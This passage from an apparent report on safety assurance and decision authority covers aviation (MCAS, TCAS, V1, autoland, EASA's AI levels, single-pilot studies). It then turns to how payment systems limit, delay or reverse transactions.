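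Suppose a program should unlock a thrust reverser only if the plane is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, but the programmer has typed "or" instead of "and". A test with both conditions true runs the line and gives the right answer, so it satisfies the Level C coverage rule. Adding a test with both false satisfies Level B, and the program still gives the right answer. Level A also requires a test in which the pilot has pulled the lever but the plane is in the air. In that test the program wrongly unlocks the reverser, so the tester finds the mistake.

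A level is evidence about the development work, and nobody can convert it into a failure rate. It also offers little protection against software that correctly implements a bad requirement.

### A thrust reverser from hazard to target

A thrust reverser can fail in two ways. It may not deploy on landing, in which case the plane still has its wheel brakes but needs more runway. Engineers might class this as major, which would allow it about once in 100,000 flight hours. The reverser may also deploy in flight, and for that failure the FAA lets the manufacturer either show that the airplane could still fly and land safely, or assume that it couldn't and treat the failure as catastrophic.

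If the manufacturer classifies unintended deployment of the thrust reverser as catastrophic, its probability must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour, no single failure may cause it, and software that could contribute to it starts at Level A.

In an example with invented figures, the reverser deploys in flight only if a valve has stuck open and the electronics also send a false command. The valve sticks unnoticed once in a million hours, and mechanics check it every 500 hours, so the chance that it is stuck at any moment is at most 1 in 2,000. False commands also occur once in a million hours. Multiplying the two gives at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, half the limit. If the airline checked the valve only every 5,000 hours, the chance of a stuck valve could reach 1 in 200. The product would then be five times the limit, and the design would also break the 1-in-1,000 rule. Even if the design meets both limits,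 the engineers must add a third safeguard, such as a separate lock, if one is practical.

### What the crew can still do

Reversibility affects the rating through what the crew can correct, though none of the five classes mentions it. This report defines consequence as the harm before any recovery, while the class in an aircraft safety assessment is closer to the harm that remains after the pilots have responded as the manufacturer expects. A failure that would destroy the plane if the pilots ignored it can be classed as only "major" if they can easily correct it.

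The manufacturer has to check that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time, without exceptional skill or strength. The warning must come while the plane and the crew can still prevent a catastrophe, so the assessment takes into account the time available to intervene. Pilots and human-factors specialists review these judgements, and complex cases may need testing in a simulator or in flight.

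But the FAA considers assigning a probability to crew error infeasible. If pilots can recognise the failure and the response doesn't overload them, analysts may assume that the pilots correct it successfully. This amounts to setting the chance of recovery in the earlier formula at 100%.

If this judgement moves a failure condition from catastrophic to major, the permitted probability rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, a factor of 10,000. The ban on single failures no longer applies, and the software can drop from Level A to Level C.

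### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. The new engines tended to push the nose up when the plane was already flying nose-high. Boeing compensated with MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

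Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A pilot could counter the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds later.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation as major in normal flight and as hazardous in an extreme manoeuvre. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, examined the reasons for the rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, pull back on the column and use the switches to relieve the force. If the problem continued, they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway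 stabiliser and cut the power to its motor.

Boeing expected pilots to react within about four seconds. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. Most airline pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's agreement.

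On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew left Bali in a 737 MAX that mechanics had just fitted with a miscalibrated sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot happened to be travelling in the cockpit, and the crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor and flew on to Jakarta. The next morning, another crew flew the same plane out of Jakarta as flight 610. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The plane dived into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

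Boeing and the FAA responded by reminding pilots of the runaway-stabiliser procedure. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser any further, but they still had to move it back with a hand wheel. At the speed they had reached, the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn, so a movement that a pilot could have reversed easily in the first few seconds had become almost impossible to reverse. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157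 people on board.

The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without simulating the faulty sensor that would activate MCAS. A faulty sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts about conflicting airspeed readings and conflicting altitude readings. The accident crews therefore faced several alarms at once, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better ways to check assumptions about how pilots respond.

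The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Boeing had spread the information over many documents and hadn't fully updated them as the design changed, which made it hard for the FAA to see how MCAS had changed. The review also called for the FAA to examine assumptions about pilots more closely.

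Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for flight 610, including the miscalibrated sensor and the crew's coordination, so the assumptions were not the only cause. Still, three crews are known to have encountered the fault, and only one landed safely, with a third pilot helping. These cases contradict an assumed recovery rate of 100%, though three are far too few to estimate the actual rate.

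The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with a revised MCAS that compared both sensors, activated only once per event, and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the column. These changes reduced the harm an error could do before the crew responded, so safety depended less on their response. The FAA now tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and not to use crew action as a substitute for sound design. But if a late or missing response would have a severe outcome, that mainly leads to closer scrutiny of the warnings and doesn't automatically put the failure in a higher severity class.

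### Risk matrices

For hazards that cut across its own departments, the FAA uses a more general risk grid, described in its *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), Order 8040.4C. A team rates each possible effect of a hazard by severity, from minimal to catastrophic, and by likelihood, from extremely improbable to frequent, then plots it on the grid. Red cells mean high risk, which requires mitigation and which only the most senior managers can accept. Yellow cells mean medium risk, which is acceptable without further mitigation as long as someone monitors it. Green cells mean low risk, which the team only has to document and report.

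The order uses many of the same words as aircraft certification but defines them differently. "Remote" means a probability from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per flight hour in the order, and from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ in certification. A failure that kills two passengers but leaves the airplane intact is catastrophic in certification and hazardous in the order. An organisation that borrows the labels without the definitions could easily misjudge a probability by a factor of 100.

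Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that grids like this can mislead even when filled in correctly. The grids use such coarse categories that very different risks share a cell, and they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Three invented hazards, placed in the order's categories, show both problems. The last column uses the order's reference figure of 10 million flight hours a year.

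| Hazard | Deaths per event | Probability per flight hour | Cell | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, airplane survives | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | hazardous, remote | 1.8 |
| B | 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | catastrophic, remote | 0.33 |
| C | 300 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | catastrophic, remote | 270 |

B and C share a cell, although C kills about 800 times as many people. A kills more than five times as many people as B, but it is in a less severe column of the same row, so no sensible colouring of the grid could give it a higher rating than B.

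Cox also showed that risk matrices can do worse than chance when more severe hazards are less likely. This is a concern for aviation, where certification requires more severe failures to be rarer.

Two features of the order reduce these problems. The likelihood axis is a continuous logarithmic scale, so a team can plot A well above B within the same row. Under the order, if a hazard is near a dividing line, the team should also consider adding the probabilities of all its more severe effects. Neither feature helps with severity, where 3 deaths and 300 remain in the same column. A team can also still describe one hazard as two, each with half the probability, so that both fall in a lower row.

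Risk matrices help people decide which hazards to look at first, but the FAA also uses the colours in its matrix to determine who may accept a risk and whether anyone has to reduce it. Matrices are usually defended as a way to set priorities, not to measure risk. The FAA describes its own as an aid to communication and setting priorities, and lets departments use other methods for hazards that affect only them. A matrix that separates hazards whose risks differ a thousandfold is useful for setting priorities even if it mixes up some that differ fivefold. But a hazard just inside the red goes to the head of a major FAA organisation, while one just outside it can stay as it is with a more junior manager's approval, even if the gap between them is smaller than the error in either estimate.

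## How aviation gives systems authority to act

The severity of a failure determines how much proof a manufacturer must give the regulator, but not whether a pilot or a machine should act when the failure happens. Under the simple three-tier rule, people would make every grave and irreversible decision. Aviation departs from that rule where people would have only seconds to decide. In those cases, either the airline decides in advance what the pilot will do or a machine chooses, and sometimes the machine also carries out its choice. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading automatically after a sharp fall in prices.

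### Rejected take-offs

If a warning light comes on while an airliner is accelerating down the runway at 40 knots (about 75 km/h), the pilot can brake, turn off the runway and ask a mechanic to look. At 140 knots, the brakes have to absorb about twelve times as much energy and the plane covers 72 metres of runway every second, so it runs off the end if the pilot brakes too late.

Pilots therefore use a speed called V1, which they work out before each take-off from the plane's weight, the runway and the weather. US regulations define it as the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop, such as applying the brakes, and still stop within the calculated distance. It is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can carry on after an engine failure and still reach a required height, normally 35 feet, within the take-off distance. If no speed meets both conditions, the plane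 is too heavy for the runway and must carry less fuel, less cargo or fewer passengers.

To reject a takeoff, a pilot must have decided and begun to stop by V1, so its common name, "decision speed", is misleading. The rules for calculating the stopping distance add a margin equal to two seconds of travel at V1, or 144 metres at 140 knots. A pilot who starts thinking about the problem only at V1 could easily use up that margin.

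The acceptable reasons for stopping become fewer as the plane speeds up. Boeing's procedures divide the take-off at 80 knots and Airbus's at 100. In outline, Boeing's are:

| Speed | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|
| Below 80 knots | a system fault, a burst tyre, unusual noise or vibration, slow acceleration, or any reason in the next row |
| 80 knots to V1 | fire, engine failure, a warning of a sudden change of wind ahead, or a plane that is unsafe or unable to fly |
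| Above V1 | a plane that can't fly |

Manufacturers also design the warning systems on modern airliners to hold back many less important alerts during the fast part of the take-off, so the pilot doesn't have to consider whether a minor fault is a reason to stop.

Carrying on after V1 also gives the crew more time. A twin-engined airliner that has lost one engine can still climb, fly a circuit while the pilots work through a checklist, and land with the whole runway in front of it. A pilot who tries to stop from above V1 has only what is left of the runway and can't reverse the decision halfway through. Following the rule therefore leaves more room to correct mistakes, even though taking off with a failed engine sounds like the bolder choice.

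The *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*, which the FAA and the industry produced in the early 1990s, examined 74 cases from 1959 to 1990 in which a jet airliner ran off the runway after a rejected take-off. In more than half of them, the pilot began to stop above V1. Only about a quarter of the 74 involved any loss of engine thrust. These figures are a good argument against stopping late, but they leave out planes that stopped safely from above V1 and planes that crashed because the pilot carried on.

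In September 2008, tyres burst on a Learjet 60 taking off from Columbia, South Carolina, and the captain decided to stop although the plane had passed V1. Pieces of tyre had damaged the plane's sensors, and when she selected reverse thrust, the engines pushed the plane forwards. Four of the six people on board died. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's inadequate maintenance of the tyres and the captain's decision to stop after V1.

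In March 2017, the pilot of a chartered MD-83 near Detroit pulled back on the control column at the normal takeoff speed, but the nose did not rise. Strong wind had jammed part of the tail while the plane was parked. The pilot abandoned the takeoff well above V1 and the plane ran off the end of the runway, but all 116 people on board survived, and the NTSB endorsed the decision. The crew couldn't have discovered the fault before V1. A machine making this decision would therefore need to detect that a plane won't fly, which is much harder than comparing its speed with V1.

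### Collision avoidance

V1 leaves the action to the pilot and settles the choice beforehand. That works because a take-off always follows the same course. Two planes can approach each other from any direction, so nobody can work out the right manoeuvre before the flight. Airliners instead carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of the controllers on the ground. It produces an instruction in five steps:

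1. About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby planes reply. The delay gives the distance, and the reply contains the other plane's altitude.
2. TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots are 8.75 nautical miles apart when 35 seconds remain.
3. At 48 seconds or less, a voice announces "traffic, traffic". The pilots should look for the other plane but not manoeuvre yet.
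4. With 15 to 35 seconds left, depending on altitude, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory" if the planes would pass too close vertically. It compares a climb with a descent, prefers the direction that keeps the planes from crossing each other's altitude, and selects the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation.
5. The two planes' TCAS units exchange their choices by radio, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

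The designers assumed that pilots would begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. A controller who reviewed each advisory first would use up much of the available time.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 of Bashkirian Airlines and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two desks while his colleague rested. Technicians had taken parts of his radar and telephone systems out of service for maintenance, including a display that would have alerted him to the conflict. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS announced "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the 757.

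The 757's pilots descended. The Tupolev's pilots had already begun to descend, and when the controller repeated his instruction, they obeyed him. The planes collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

TCAS had issued compatible instructions, and the planes would have missed each other if both crews had followed them. The German investigators also blamed the international, national and manufacturers' instructions on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an additional aid. Seventeen months earlier, the captain of a Japan Airlines 747 had also followed a controller's instruction to descend when TCAS advised a climb, and his plane narrowly missed a DC-10.

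In 2003, ICAO, the UN's aviation organisation, made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the plane. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving instructions that affect that plane's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

There are good reasons to follow TCAS over the controller here, even if controllers are better judges of traffic in general. TCAS measures the distance between the aircraft every second, while a controller's radar picture is several seconds old. A controller can speak to only one crew at a time and may not know what TCAS has announced. Most importantly, an avoidance manoeuvre only works if the two crews do opposite things. If each crew decides for itself whom to trust, they can collide even though both made sensible decisions.

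Pilots don't always follow collision avoidance advisories. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes radar records of pilots' responses around Boston. Only about 13% of pilots reacted as promptly and strongly as the designers had assumed. About 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or weakly, and about 24% moved in the wrong direction. Some of the last group had probably seen the other plane and judged that they were safe. The records are old and come from one busy area, so they don't give a current worldwide rate.

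Later software reverses its advisory if one of the planes does the opposite of what TCAS announced. Airbus also let the autopilot fly the advisory, which European regulators first approved on the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on, it starts the manoeuvre by itself, and the pilots watch and can switch it off. This removes the pilot's reaction time and most of the reason for the weak and late responses.

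Designers also prevent TCAS from issuing resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, because a sudden manoeuvre near the ground can be as dangerous as the other plane. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided at about 300 feet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The jet's pilots had heard the alert "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds earlier, but TCAS does not issue instructions to climb or descend at that height.

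### Automatic landing

In dense fog, a pilot may not see the runway until the plane is almost on it. Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s by following radio beams from the ground. How much the pilot must be able to see depends on what the plane can do after a failure.

A *fail-passive* system switches itself off after a failure without pushing the plane off its path. A pilot then has to land by hand or climb away for another attempt, called a go-around. Crews using such a system have a decision height, often 50 feet, at which they must go around if they can't see enough of the runway or its lights. At a normal rate of descent, 50 feet leaves about four seconds, so a pilot who still couldn't see anything would have almost no chance of taking over safely.

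A *fail-operational* system has enough independent channels to complete the landing after one of them fails. Its crews use an alert height, usually 100 or 200 feet. They go around if a channel fails above that height and let the landing continue if one fails below it. With such a system, the backup is a second channel instead of a pilot who can see, and an airline may get permission to land with no decision height. The wheels can then touch down before anyone has seen the runway.

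The same failure leads to different actions because the risk depends on when it happens. Suppose a plane has two channels, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours, and takes 30 seconds to get from the alert height to the end of the landing. The chance that a given channel fails in those 30 seconds is about 1 in 1.2 million. If the other channel has already failed, that is also the chance of losing automatic control close to the ground. If both are working at the alert height and fail independently, the chance of losing both is less than one in a trillion. A crew that continued with one channel from above the alert height would therefore give up nearly all of the protection, while a crew that goes around loses only a few minutes and some fuel.

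This depends on the channels getting correct information. In February 2009, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines 737 approaching Amsterdam indicated that the plane was on the ground when it was almost 2,000 feet up. The automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle, as it should just before touchdown. The crew noticed the loss of speed too late, and nine people died. The throttle had authority to take a dangerous action based on one altimeter, and nothing checked that altimeter against the other.

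Emergency autoland goes further because it is designed for when no pilot can help. The FAA first approved Garmin's system in 2020 for a small single-engine Piper. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It selects an airport by distance, weather, runway length and fuel, broadcasts the landing plan by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can take back control by switching off the autopilot.

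The first real use came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system started by itself when the cabin air became dangerously thin, and landed the plane at an airport near Denver. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots had put on oxygen masks, remained conscious and chose to leave the system in control. The radio broadcasts still reported an incapacitated pilot. One landing is little evidence of reliability, and this one was supervised in practice because the pilots could have stopped it.

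Emergency autoland also departs from the idea that a machine should act alone only if someone can undo its errors. If the only pilot is unconscious and the system waits for approval, the plane will eventually crash. A system that landed successfully nine times in ten would still be far better than nothing, though no airline would accept that rate for ordinary landings. The case for giving a machine authority therefore depends on what will happen if it does nothing.

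### Scales of automation

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank at MIT described ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and decides whether to inform anyone. At one of the middle levels, the computer needs a person's approval before it acts. At the next, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined this in 2000 by separating four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. TCAS automates the first three almost completely. On most airliners the pilot carries out the action, while on some Airbus planes the autopilot does. Rating TCAS with a single number would hide the gap between choosing an action and carrying it out, which mattered at Überlingen, where one crew did not follow its TCAS instruction.

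The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its levels for AI on the four functions. It set out the levels in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance for applicants and not yet law. It classifies only systems that contain a machine-learning model, so TCAS and most existing autoland systems have no level.

| Level | Who decides | What the person can do | Example |
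|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | the person, with better information | decide everything | a prediction of another plane's path |
| 1B | the person, with suggested options | accept, change or ignore the suggestion | a proposed radio frequency |
| 2A | the person, or the system under the person's direction | check every decision and intervene in every action | a landing that the pilot can abandon |
| 2B | the person and the system, which share tasks | intervene in every action | a virtual co-pilot |
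| 3A | the system | override some decisions after an alert, for safety or security | one operator watching a fleet of drones |
| 3B | the system | nothing, as nobody is involved | |

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. On EASA's scale, a person's authority is full up to Level 2A, partial at 2B and limited at 3A. The division of tasks is fixed at 2A, but at 2B the pilot and the system can change it during the flight, which requires them to communicate and keep track of the same situation. In EASA's example of a descent, the system controls the plane's speed while the pilot controls its attitude without touching the throttles.

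A system keeps one level throughout its life, the highest that any of its functions reaches. If the applicant is in doubt, the higher level applies. EASA also tells applicants to assess the whole task rather than each small function, because nobody expects a pilot to supervise every internal calculation, and counting those would make the level too high.

Each system has an assurance level as well as an AI level. The assurance level depends on how bad the system's failure would be, as with Levels A to E for ordinary software. Together, the two levels determine how much evidence the applicant must provide. A suggestion that could contribute to a crash may therefore need stronger evidence than an automatic action that could cause only a delay.

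For now, EASA's limit on criticality is stricter than its limit on authority. EASA will initially refuse machine-learning components that need assurance Level A or B, whatever their AI level. This restricts models trained on labelled examples to Level C or below. Models that find patterns in unlabelled data are restricted to Level D. Applicants can't obtain a lower level for the component by adding other protections around it, as they sometimes can with conventional software. EASA set these limits because there are no accepted methods yet for meeting some of the most demanding objectives.

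A learned model has no line of code for each requirement, so a tester can't trace requirements to code as DO-178C requires. Under EASA's substitute, "learning assurance", the developer has to show that the training data are correct and representative, that the model performs well on data not used in training, and that it stays reliable under all foreseeable conditions. The developer must also define those conditions precisely and analyse what happens outside them. The resulting system should be no riskier than an equivalent conventional one.

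Issue 02 contains no assurance objectives for Levels 3A and 3B. Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, said in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that Level 3B would require "extremely powerful safety and security analyses" and an ethical assessment. He added that people would still fully oversee the design of every system, even those that nobody can override in operation.

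Neither classification measures how much time a person has to intervene. A pilot supervising a Level 2A landing can formally override it at any moment, but that authority may be of little use in fog, four seconds from the ground. During those seconds, the system is closer to Level 3B. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledged that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself. It suggested that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, which would have been a useful question to ask about MCAS.

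### EASA's draft rules

EASA has begun to turn the concept paper into rules. In November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The specifications respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The Act leaves most of civil aviation to the industry's own legislation (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), so EASA has to write those requirements into aviation rules.

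The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period ended in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to the comments.

The first proposal is generic. A second will apply it to individual fields such as aircraft design, air traffic control and crew licensing. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned to publish this second proposal in 2026. Much of the practical effect depends on it, because what counts as "effective oversight" differs between a pilot with both hands on the controls and a mechanic who can look at a photograph of a corroded part for ten minutes.

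In June 2026, EASA also published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the person is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

The blog essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) describes two kinds of oversight in the draft. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate system monitors in the person's place. Delegated oversight resembles a fail-operational autopilot, where one channel guards against another's failure. It would need the same independence, because two models trained on the same data might miss the same hazard.

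The essay also describes a proposed credit for a "net safety benefit". If a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, the applicant could get its required assurance level lowered by one step, though not for the most catastrophic failures. The credit takes into account the harm a system prevents as well as the harm its failure causes, which clearly matters for emergency autoland. But estimates of the benefit will often rest on assumptions about what pilots would have done without the system, and the 737 MAX is a warning about relaxing requirements based on such assumptions.

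### One pilot in the cockpit

European rules require two pilots on all jet airliners and on other commercial planes with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Airlines could then carry fewer pilots on long flights. A later step would be single-pilot operations from take-off to landing. The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated, and that new systems, procedures and training could cover the second pilot's remaining duties.

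EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre first described how two pilots share the work of coordinating the flight, controlling the plane, managing its path and dealing with problems. It then examined how each part would change with one pilot asleep. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines this analysis with literature reviews, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an A320 simulator to study sleepiness, fatigue and boredom. The other, in Munich in September 2024, used an A350 simulator to study normal flight and system failures.

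Pilots may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully before they take control. Under the new concept, one pilot would fly alone for periods of 120 to 150 minutes. If something went wrong in that time, that pilot would have to deal with it while waking the other pilot and explaining the situation.

In the A320 experiment, crews reported difficulty working as a team again after ending a rest period early. The researchers had given them no procedure for the handover briefing, and a good one might reduce the problem. They found no effect of recent sleep on the crews' performance, but the experiment had few participants, and earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. In the A350 experiment, most pilots had trouble keeping to the prescribed recovery period. Several considered a fixed waiting time unrealistic, especially if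 the captain was the one waiting.

A sleeping colleague is therefore a backup for problems that develop over half an hour, but not for a collision warning, which may give the pilot 35 seconds. The plane also needs some way to tell if the pilot who is awake falls ill, since the person who would normally notice is asleep. So taking one person out of the cockpit means giving machines more authority, both to detect that the other can't fly and to keep the plane safe until help arrives.

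The conclusion, published in June 2025, was that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. EASA listed five main concerns: detecting a pilot's incapacity, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as going to the toilet. EASA applied the conclusion to the cruise concept, and the consortium examined full single-pilot operations in a separate report. Some coverage, including AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), instead presented the conclusion as a finding about single-pilot flying in general.

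The finding does not establish that flying with one pilot awake is more dangerous. Rutten and colleagues note several times that manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems meant to support the handover briefings, so the study couldn't estimate how well those systems would work. Manufacturers are asking for the change, and under the usual approach to certification they must provide the evidence, though they could object that the study judged an unfinished design.

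Pilots' organisations welcomed the result. In a statement republished in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, they called it "not a final verdict" but a reminder not to sacrifice safety for commercial convenience. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, had already argued in a position paper that safety tends to suffer when economic gains come first. Pilots have their jobs as well as safety at stake, and manufacturers want to sell planes. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research.

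EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors whether the pilots are alert and well. It wants them to prove the benefits in ordinary two-pilot flights before anyone considers a smaller crew. On those flights a second pilot can still correct the new systems' mistakes, but the flights will produce little evidence about how a single pilot copes when those systems fail.

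## How payments and trading limit, delay and reverse actions

How reversible a payment is depends mostly on the rules of the system that carries it. Under different rules, a £200 payment can be reversible four months later or final within ten seconds. Banks, exchanges and regulators write those rules, so in finance people can partly choose how reversible an action will be. Every choice involves a trade-off, because recipients want to be sure of keeping the money.

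### Cards, wires and instant payments

Suppose a buyer pays £200 by card for a bicycle that never arrives. She can ask her bank for a chargeback, and Visa and Mastercard generally allow about 120 days to request one. The bank takes the £200 back from the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller. The seller can object, for example with proof of delivery, and the card network decides if the banks can't agree. If the seller has disappeared, the seller's bank normally bears the loss, so it has a reason to check new sellers and hold back some of their takings.

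A chargeback is a second payment in the opposite direction, and it can also be wrong, because some customers claim that a parcel never arrived when it did. So even an honest seller can't be certain of keeping the money until about four months have passed.

Banks use wire systems, such as Fedwire in the US and CHAPS in the UK, for large sums. Once a wire settles, it is final, so the sender's bank can ask for the money back but can't take it. A company that sells a building for £50 million can therefore hand over the keys without worrying that the buyer will cancel the payment later.

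Instant payments are as final as wires and leave almost no time to intervene. EU rules require banks in the euro area to deliver an instant payment in euros within ten seconds, at any hour. This lets a plumber receive the money before leaving the house, but it also lets a fraudster move a victim's money through several other accounts while the victim is still on the phone.

| | Card | Wire | Instant payment |
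|---|---|---|---|
| When the recipient gets the money | usually after a day or more | same day, often within minutes | within seconds |
| Can the payer's bank take it back? | yes, by chargeback | no | no |
| Who usually loses if the recipient vanishes | the seller or the seller's bank | the payer | the payer, or both banks if UK refund rules apply |

### Limits and second signatures

The simplest control is a limit on the amount. The UK's instant payment system, Faster Payments, caps each payment at £1 million, and many banks set much lower limits for personal customers. EU customers can set their own maximum for instant payments, per payment or per day. A computer can enforce such a limit without human judgement because it only has to compare two numbers. A daily limit is harder to get around than a per-payment limit, which anyone can avoid by splitting a large sum into smaller payments.

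For large or unusual payments, banks also use "maker-checker", in which one employee enters a payment and another must approve it before the bank sends it. This control fails if the checker makes the same mistake as the maker.

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, reconstructed the error from an internal account and people familiar with the event. In mid-March, a filter for sanctions violations had blocked four payments to the customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they stayed stuck, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. A second official missed the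 error and approved the entry, and the bank processed it at the start of the next business day.

A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry took effect, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later. This employee was looking at different information from the first two, which is probably a better safeguard than having another person approve the same information. A hard limit would have been better still, because the sum was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets and almost any limit would have rejected it.

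Citigroup said that no money left the bank. According to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, a spokesperson added that the bank could not have executed a payment of that size and that other controls would have stopped the funds from leaving. The claim is believable for $81 trillion, but less so for a mistake that looks like an ordinary large payment. Gandel and Franklin also report that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, and 13 the year before. They use "near miss" to mean that a bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money.

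In August 2020, Citigroup accidentally wired about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, when it meant to pay them about $8 million in interest. The three people who approved the payment had all misunderstood the same software settings. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and a court initially ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022. A "final" payment can therefore still be reversed in law, but doing so may take years and require a lawsuit.

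### Name checks, holds and refunds

Many fraud victims make the payment themselves because someone has deceived them. The industry calls this authorised push payment fraud. Limits and second signatures do little about it because the customer wants to send the money.

One response is for the payer's bank to check the payee's name before sending the payment. It asks the recipient's bank whether the name matches the account number, and tells the payer if it doesn't. Large UK banks introduced this check in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it free of charge since October 2025. It catches typing errors and some fraud while the payer can still stop, but the payer can ignore the warning. It also doesn't help if the fraudster has told the victim the true name on the account, perhaps by saying it belongs to a "colleague" handling the case.

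The UK also gives banks more time. They normally have until the end of the next business day to deliver a payment, but since October 2024 they can delay some payments by up to 72 hours. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) explains that the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect this kind of fraud and must need the time to contact the customer. An EU bank that suspects fraud in an instant payment has little choice but to refuse it within the ten seconds.

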